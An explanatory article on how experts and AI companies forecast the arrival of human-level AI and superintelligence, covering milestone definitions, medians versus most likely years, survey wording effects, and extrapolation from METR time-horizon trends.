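# When superintelligent AI will arrive: why experts disagree, and how to read AI companies' timelines

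## What a forecast of superintelligence is about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. No such system exists yet. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, have all predicted human-level AI within a few years. A small field of forecasters, economists and AI researchers tries to estimate dates for human-level AI and for what would follow it. People in the field call these estimates "timelines".

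*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is at the near end of the forecasts published in 2026. It predicts that AI good enough to replace a company's entire AI research staff will probably exist at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At the far end is the expert panel forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave 2050 for commercially available AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all desk work, assuming such AI arrives this century.

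One forecast is about a research system inside a company and the other is about a product that employers could buy, so strictly speaking neither is a forecast of superintelligence. A person could in principle believe both. Some of the gap is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and the rest comes from people predicting dates for different events under different assumptions.

### The milestones and their order

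The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from dealing with people and judging wisely to coming up with new science. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify under this definition because, although they can do things no individual could, they are worse than a single brain at many others. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community. The biographical entry *Nick Bostrom* gives his later wording, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field that matters.

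"Much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" are fine for philosophy and awkward for forecasting, because two people can agree on everything that happens and still disagree about whether it has happened yet. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from a group that specialises in AI timelines, therefore comes with a threshold. An AI counts as superintelligent when, on nearly every cognitive task, it is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional. To measure these distances, the group imagines an unlimited supply of trained people, finds the percentile at which the AI would fall among them, and converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median, written *s*. The condition is then

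*s*(AI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

On a scale where the median human scores zero, the AI has to score three times as high as the best human. If the best person in a profession is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above it, a level that fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach. No exam could confirm that directly, but the threshold makes clear that forecasters mean an AI much more capable than one that beats experts by a little.

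The same group places four milestones before superintelligence, in this order:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do AI research so well that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
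| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; in the group's test, this means being able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans, by the margin defined above, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The automated coder can also use at most 5% of the company's computing power, and the SAR's research judgement at most 1%. Without these limits, a system that matched the staff but was prohibitively expensive to run would count, and the forecast dates would be earlier.

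AI research comes first in the table because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a SAR to reach TED-AI or superintelligence quickly this way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence for the SAR is not evidence for the next step, which may depend on things like collecting data in fields far from AI research. They also define superintelligence differently. Tadepalli counts TED-AI as superintelligence, while Mowshowitz applies the term to the SAR as well. "Superintelligence in 2027" can therefore refer to any of three rows in the table, and readers have to check which one is meant.

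Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work, is an older and vaguer term than most of these. The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using it, except as a loose name for the whole set of milestones. Others still use it, but with their own definitions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses it to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The forecasting site Metaculus has a four-part definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and too lax because it doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas. An AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Wording alone can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median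 answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, although, as 80,000 Hours objects, an occupation is only a bundle of tasks.

Forecasters use time horizons to judge how far off the milestones are. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human rather than the AI. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. This means the model succeeds roughly four times in five on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. The number depends on the success rate and heavily on the tasks, so it is close to meaningless when quoted without both. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify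 SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times longer on software work that is easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and perhaps two or three times shorter on tasks drawn at random from AI companies' own work.

### Median, quartiles and most likely year

No serious forecaster believes in a single year. What they have is a set of probabilities spread over many years, and the date in the headline is one number taken from that spread. Suppose an invented forecaster, Ruth, gives these chances that the first SAR appears in a given year, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down:

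| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 20% | 35% |
| 2029 | 14% | 49% |
| 2030 | 10% | 59% |
| 2031 | 7% | 66% |
| 2032 | 5% | 71% |
| 2033 | 4% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

Ruth's most likely year, or mode, is 2028. Her median, the point at which the running total reaches 50%, is the start of 2030. Her quartiles, the points at which it reaches 25% and 75%, are the middle of 2028 and the end of 2033. A journalist could accurately report that she "predicts 2028" or that she "predicts 2030".

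The mode comes before the median because the forecast is lopsided. The SAR cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive very late or never, and those possibilities make the median later without making any one late year likely. AI progress also currently depends on fast growth in computing power, investment and staff, and the AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that this growth will slow in the near future as chips, money or energy run short. If the SAR has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year will be lower than during the fast growth. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085, so his median is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date.

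The best-known case of confusing the most likely year with the median concerns *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Many readers took the title as the authors' prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The announcement in Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had already put Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and those of other team members in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It also suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, one faster than about four in five of the futures they could imagine.

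When the group published longer timelines at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians and reported a bigger retreat than had taken place. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) sets like against like. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Both had really become less bullish, by about three or four years. (By November 2026 they had swung back towards 2027.)

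### The conditions attached to a date

Ruth's table assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Conditions like this often appear in a footnote, but they can matter as much as the date. Suppose Ruth's view of the technology stays the same, but she now allows for a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to rule out a SAR before 2035. Every running total in her table then shrinks by three tenths. The chance by the end of 2029 falls from 49% to 34%, and her median moves from the start of 2030 to early 2033.

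Real forecasts are also conditional on nothing major interrupting AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but in the same post they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, so their date assumes that their advice is not followed. Following it could make a large difference. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Lifland, described to Axios, for its *First look* (2026), a plan under which development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Alexander's dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause. In the same essay, however, Alexander gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI passes the point where humans could no longer stop it, and thinks such a pause could add 20 to 50 years. Forecasters at Sentinel excluded both slowdowns and catastrophes when they estimated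 when AI would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They arrived at a range of 2028 to 2050, and the median of their individual medians was 2039.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast has a different kind of condition. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that condition, the panel's median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the unconditional chances, about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes as likely as not sometime between those years. This calculation is rough because each figure is a separate median across the panel, but it shows that reading the forecast as "experts say 2050" puts the date several years too early.

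### In the laboratory, on sale, in the economy

A company could have a SAR for months before anyone outside knew. It would have good reason to keep the system for internal use, since the most valuable thing a SAR can do is work on the next model. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asked about a later milestone. Its AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, so a system used only inside a laboratory would not count, however capable, and neither would one that only a government could afford.

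Changing the economy takes longer still, because employers have to buy the system, fit it to their work and get past regulators. The "diffusion gap" is Alexander's term for the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. Alexander gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. The personal computer took about twenty years, by Alexander's estimate, to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. AI might spread faster because it can do much of the installing and training itself.

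Ruth can give all three kinds of date from one view of the future. Her median for a SAR inside a company is 2030. She thinks that research will take three more years to produce AGI at a price businesses will pay, which gives 2033, and that it will be another eight years before AI is doing half of all office work, which gives 2041. An AI researcher might quote the first date, an investor the second and a labour minister the third. Readers who saw the three dates side by side in a newspaper would think they came from experts who disagreed.

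Her gaps can be added up this neatly only because she is certain of them. When the gaps are uncertain, medians don't simply add up, and a long tail of slow outcomes will usually push the later dates back further. In Alexander's essay, the median for AGI is 2034, with quartiles at 2027 and 2045, and adding the ten-year median for diffusion gives about 2044 for automating half of knowledge work. But the scenario Alexander finds most likely has AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Alexander also expects AI to need only about four years, at the median, to get from AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, so superhuman AI would probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through offices.

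Some people expect very capable AI and a fairly ordinary economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. Even in a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts forecast annual economic growth of around 4%, compared with the 2.5% that the median respondent expected without that assumption. In the same scenario, they forecast that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Someone who holds this view can expect very capable AI quite soon and still put economic upheaval decades away, or give no date for it.

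## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

Since at least 2009, researchers have surveyed experts about when they expect advanced AI. In each survey, many experts answer the same question about when a milestone will arrive, so the spread of their answers shows how much they disagree. Nearly all of the surveys are about human-level AI, under various names, and only a few include a follow-up question about superintelligence.

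### Surveys before ChatGPT

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Asked how soon after that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, the median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. One of the four groups consisted of people who had attended conferences on AGI, and they probably already believed that it was coming.

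The best-known series of surveys is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060, only one year earlier.

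A 2022 forecasting tournament also brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. A good record on those questions may not carry over to AI, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had.

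### The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated its survey on a much larger scale. It found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers who had published at six leading machine-learning venues in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. It got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to leave out tasks where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt, and assume that science continues without major disruption. The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered this question was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

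The 50% date had moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences and the new one added four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. So researchers had changed their minds, and the obvious cause is ChatGPT, which came out between the surveys.

But their expectations for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys included 32 of the same tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-40 pop song. On average, the 50% dates for these tasks came only one year closer, and for 11 of them the dates moved further away. A general speed-up would explain some of the difference, because it affects distant dates more than near ones. If progress became fast enough to bring a date eight years away forward by one year, a date 38 years away would come forward by about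 five. That still leaves eight years of the 13-year shift unexplained. It looks as if many respondents based their long-range date more on a feeling about whether human-level AI was near or far than on a calculation, and that ChatGPT changed this feeling.

AI Impacts asked a smaller group how likely it is that, once HLMI exists, machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years and within thirty. The median of the 282 answers was 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. The thirty-year median was 50% in 2016. This is an easier target than superintelligence in the usual sense, because "vastly better" could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, and under the second reading a machine no smarter than a person would count if it cost almost nothing to run.

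A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, followed by a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years, gives roughly a 30% chance of such machines by 2077, plus some chance that HLMI arrives after 2047 and the next step is quick. The typical AI researcher in 2023 took superintelligence seriously but did not expect it soon. Researchers were also split on the usual argument for a fast transition, in which AI takes over research and speeds up its own improvement. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about even odds.

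There is some reason to trust these researchers, who know the technology first-hand and gained nothing by giving one date rather than another. However, as Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the date depends on things like investment that they may know little about. The survey also took little effort, since respondents only typed three numbers into boxes, in between questions on other subjects, and nobody would hold them to their answers.

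The 15% response rate may not be a serious weakness, because most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. One exception was authors with more than 1,000 citations, who were 69% as likely to take part as the average author on the list. But these checks only cover traits that are visible from outside, such as citation counts, so they can't show whether people who find the whole subject silly tend to delete the email. Survey methods also can't fix a bias that may arise before anyone is surveyed, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this among the possible biases.

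Most people still quote the 2023 figures. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for newer numbers the following July, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. In November 2026 Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If most researchers want their field to slow down, it is hard to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship, though worry could also bias those forecasts towards earlier dates.

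### How the wording moves the date

The 2047 date comes from a question about tasks. AI Impacts asked another 774 people when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers, and they put the chance at 50% by 2116. The gap between the task and occupation dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

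Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. One difference is that only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that before the occupations question, people had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that. Someone who has just thought about such a hard case will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who is only asked about "every task".

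If that is the explanation, it isn't clear which date is better. Respondents who gave the later date had thought longer, but they had also just been led towards the examples most likely to make AI look far off. A third approach gives a date close to the earlier one. Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those answers at a constant pace gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 from the question about tasks and 93 from the question about occupations.

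The form of the question matters as well. Half of the respondents got fixed probabilities, which means they had to say in how many years the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got fixed years, and had to say how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 50, for occupations). Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, sets out the raw answers:

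| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixed probabilities* | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| *Fixed years* | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

On the question about tasks, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put even odds 20 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put them 40 years away. The survey assigned the two versions at random, so the wording must have caused the gap. After Grace and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the answers, the figures were 17 and 34 years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two. The version with fixed years also produced later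 dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Perhaps respondents who are shown 10, 20 and 40 years assume that the sensible range is about that wide and spread their probability over it. A change of format can double the estimated time to the milestone, so many respondents evidently had no date in mind before the survey and made one up. Even if researchers as a group had perfect judgement, the format alone would make a date from this survey uncertain by most of a decade in either direction.

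### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. To produce the combined forecast of "50% by 2047", Grace and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing the chance that the milestone has arrived by any given year. They used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine its shape, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found some large errors, including one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors have little effect on the combined forecast, which is nearly the same when the curves match every point exactly.

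The next step was to average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's chance that the milestone has arrived by year *t*, and there are *n* people, the combined forecast is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

The headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Averaging people's dates directly would be simpler but very misleading, because a date can be arbitrarily late but not arbitrarily early. The mean answer to "how many years until a 50% chance of full automation?" was about 784,000 years because a handful of people entered enormous numbers.

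Averaging probabilities avoids that problem, but the result still depends on which average is used. Suppose five researchers give chances of 5%, 10%, 30%, 90% and 95% for some year. The mean is 46% and the median is 30%. Both are fair summaries, and with real answers the two methods can give dates many years apart. The mean also changes little when a sceptical forecaster becomes much more sceptical. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. That method doesn't work for this survey, however, because many of the fitted curves reach practically 0% or 100%, and a single person who is certain would then override everyone else.

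Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data using medians and combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for tasks alone. Both analyses use the same survey answers, so the 26-year difference between the 50% dates shows how much a headline forecast depends on analysts' choices. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that medians are better than means, so 2073 is an alternative to the 2047 estimate rather than a correction of it.

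The spread of answers is the more useful part of the reanalysis. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance of automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. On occupations, the estimates for years late in the century cluster near zero and near certainty. "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" is therefore a poor summary, because hardly anyone holds that middle view. Many expect it much sooner, and many others expect it much later, if at all.

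### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Some of these weaknesses come from surveying busy people only once. The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Panellists regularly answer new questions and give their reasons, so they have more practice at forecasting than people who respond to a one-off AI Impacts survey. The institute can also track how the same people's views change.

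The panel's forecast of AGI for 2050 comes from the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI. Because the system has to meet this standard in every such occupation, one that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and engineers but was mediocre at a single uncommon desk job would not count.

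The panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that this system had arrived, not the year of its arrival. The forecast date could be later, because experts argue and some may want to see a system at work for a year or two before they accept that it meets the definition. A footnote in the institute's post also describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This requires more skill but less breadth than the definition in the main text.

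The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065, but these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that was 80% likely. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date on the same assumption was 2047. Without the assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, the unconditional median is about 2057.

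The calculation is rough, and not only because the probability may not build up evenly. The 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and they may belong to different people. Take an invented panel of three:

| | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if so | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2060 | 35% | 33% |
| Ben | 80% | 2040 | 65% | 52% |
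| Carl | 60% | 2050 | 50% | 30% |

This three-person panel has the same median chance (80%) and median year (2050) as the real panel, so the shortcut again gives 40% by 2050, half of 80%. But the median of the three people's own probabilities for 2050 is 33%. With some other combinations of answers, the shortcut's figure would be too low instead. The error for the real panel can't be determined without its members' individual answers, so 2057 is best read as "the later 2050s".

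Superforecasters' date is now three years earlier than the experts', whereas in the 2022 tournament it was 14 years later. The comparison is loose because the definitions and the people differ, but superforecasters also moved more than experts in other answers on the panel. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase in the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

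The panel's short-range forecasts seem at odds with its date for AGI. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. So the typical expert expects AI to reach this level by about 2030, but AGI to take another twenty years.

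Such a gap can be reasonable, because software is one field among many, AI companies have put enormous effort into it, and the definition also requires a product on sale at a tolerable price. But the experts may not have updated their long-range date to match what they believe about the next few years, as seems to have happened with the AI researchers in 2022. The pace of progress gives this explanation some support. Before the survey wave closed, METR's figure for the Mythos preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected for the end of the year.

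A median also doesn't show how divided the panel is. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, experts in a 2025 survey wave estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower. The experts had access to the same published evidence, and the question left very little room for argument over definitions, so their disagreement was about how fast AI would improve.

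### Volunteers and enthusiasts

Who answers a survey can matter more than how its questions are worded. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people filled in the survey behind AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). Most of it was about benchmark scores for the coming year, but it also asked about HLMI, defined much as in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. The AI researchers' date, from just over a year earlier, was 2047.

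Some of the 17-year difference must reflect progress between the surveys, including OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the later one was open, but some also reflects who responded. About three-quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes this combination of views as fairly common in the AI safety community. People who think transformative AI is close are more likely to work on its risks and to fill in a long survey about it. Their dates may still be right, since people who follow a subject closely are often ahead of those who don't, but the survey alone can't show whether the dates reflect closer attention or enthusiasm.

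The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar selection problem, because its forecasters choose their own questions and the ones who predict AGI are mostly people who find it interesting. The site partly makes up for this by scoring predictions and letting users revise them at any time. In December 2024 its forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, according to 80,000 Hours, on the four-part definition that includes robotics. In 2020 their median had been about fifty years away. No survey of researchers has moved nearly so far. Scoring helps less than it might seem to, though, because nobody gets a score on an AGI question until AGI arrives or a deadline passes. Until then, forecasters can look sensible by staying close to the crowd. The median also changes continually, so a Metaculus forecast is of little use without the date on which someone looked it up.

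Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon after. National security practitioners are experienced at judging threats, but most don't build or test AI models, and they probably got much of their view from AI companies and the press. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what governments may be preparing for, but weak independent evidence about the technology.

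### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The people who build the most advanced AI should know something that outsiders don't, but they also have money and reputations at stake. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. They published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*.

Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults. Both groups were judging the same event, so the 52-percentage-point difference reflects a real disagreement about what AI will be able to do. One such discovery would still fall far short of superintelligence, or even AGI, since an AI could earn a Nobel prize in chemistry and be very bad at running a small business.

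Their answers about their own jobs are harder to compare. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. The average estimates were 75% of working time for staff and 28% for US workers, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Both groups could be right about their own jobs, because many of Anthropic's employees write software, which AI does unusually well, while many US workers are nurses, drivers or shop assistants.

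The two groups had similar opinions of what AI can already do. This counts against the simplest explanation, that staff expect more because they have seen abilities the public doesn't know about. But the groups differed in their experience of using AI. Among staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. People whose own jobs have changed that much in a year or two have a reason to expect more change, but that reason comes from one kind of work at one company and may not hold elsewhere.

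Staff have other reasons to expect fast progress. Many employees of AI companies own shares that would be worth far more if AI advanced quickly, and people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic. These influences needn't involve dishonesty. The survey can't separate them from real knowledge, because the people with the best view of the technology also chose to work on it and profit from it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a smaller study, has a related difficulty because its 25 interviewees were chosen for their closeness to the subject. All of them either worked at leading AI companies or had published on recursive improvement, yet they still disagreed about timelines.

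Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for US adults, and different beliefs about how much time AI saves explained the largest part of the gap. Even the public's figure is higher than the roughly 4% that experts in the National Bureau of Economic Research paper forecast for a world of rapid AI progress. But those experts forecast growth directly, while Anthropic's model calculated the public's figure from answers to questions about AI and their work, so most of the US adults surveyed might not see it as their own view.

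## Models that turn trends into a date

A trend model is a calculation that anyone can check and redo, whereas survey respondents usually give a year without showing how they arrived at it. The forecaster picks something measurable about AI, estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as the milestone, and extends the trend until it reaches that level. Every step involves judgement, so two people can agree on the data and still get dates many years apart.

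### From a time horizon to a date

Most of these models start from time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models going back to 2019, and over that period the horizons have grown roughly exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals. If the doubling time is *D* months, then

months to the milestone = *D* × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

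Suppose a forecaster starts from 3.1 hours, METR's 80% horizon for the Mythos preview in May 2026, and decides that an AI could replace a company's programmers once its horizon reaches one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 645-fold, or about 9.3 doublings. That would take 37 months, until June 2029, if the horizon doubles every four months, and 51 months, until August 2030, if it doubles every five and a half.

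The AI Futures Project has used both of these doubling times, and the data fit a wider range. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original estimate was seven months, but models released in 2024 and 2025 fit a doubling time of about three and a half months. With these two figures, the date in the example ranges from early 2029 to October 2031. The faster rate may not last. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from 2024. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that this had caused the speed-up, and that the speed-up would fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used for training.

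The required horizon is harder to estimate than the doubling time. In the same post, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. The table shows both values and two in between, all applied to the same starting point.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | 4 months each | 5.5 months each | First takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
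|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | January 2029 | November 2027 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | August 2030 | June 2028 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | May 2031 | August 2028 |
| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2033 | February 2029 |

Requiring a horizon of three work-years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by six months at the faster steady rate, nearly nine at the slower one, and about two in the last column. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029 and even the most demanding requirement is met by then. If every doubling instead takes 10% longer, the horizon doesn't reach one work-year until February 2031.

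The AI Futures Project expects that AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point, but that could be next year or in 2045. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, replacing the bending curve with steady doublings delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

Errors in METR's measurements matter less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months in the example. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which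 would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time.

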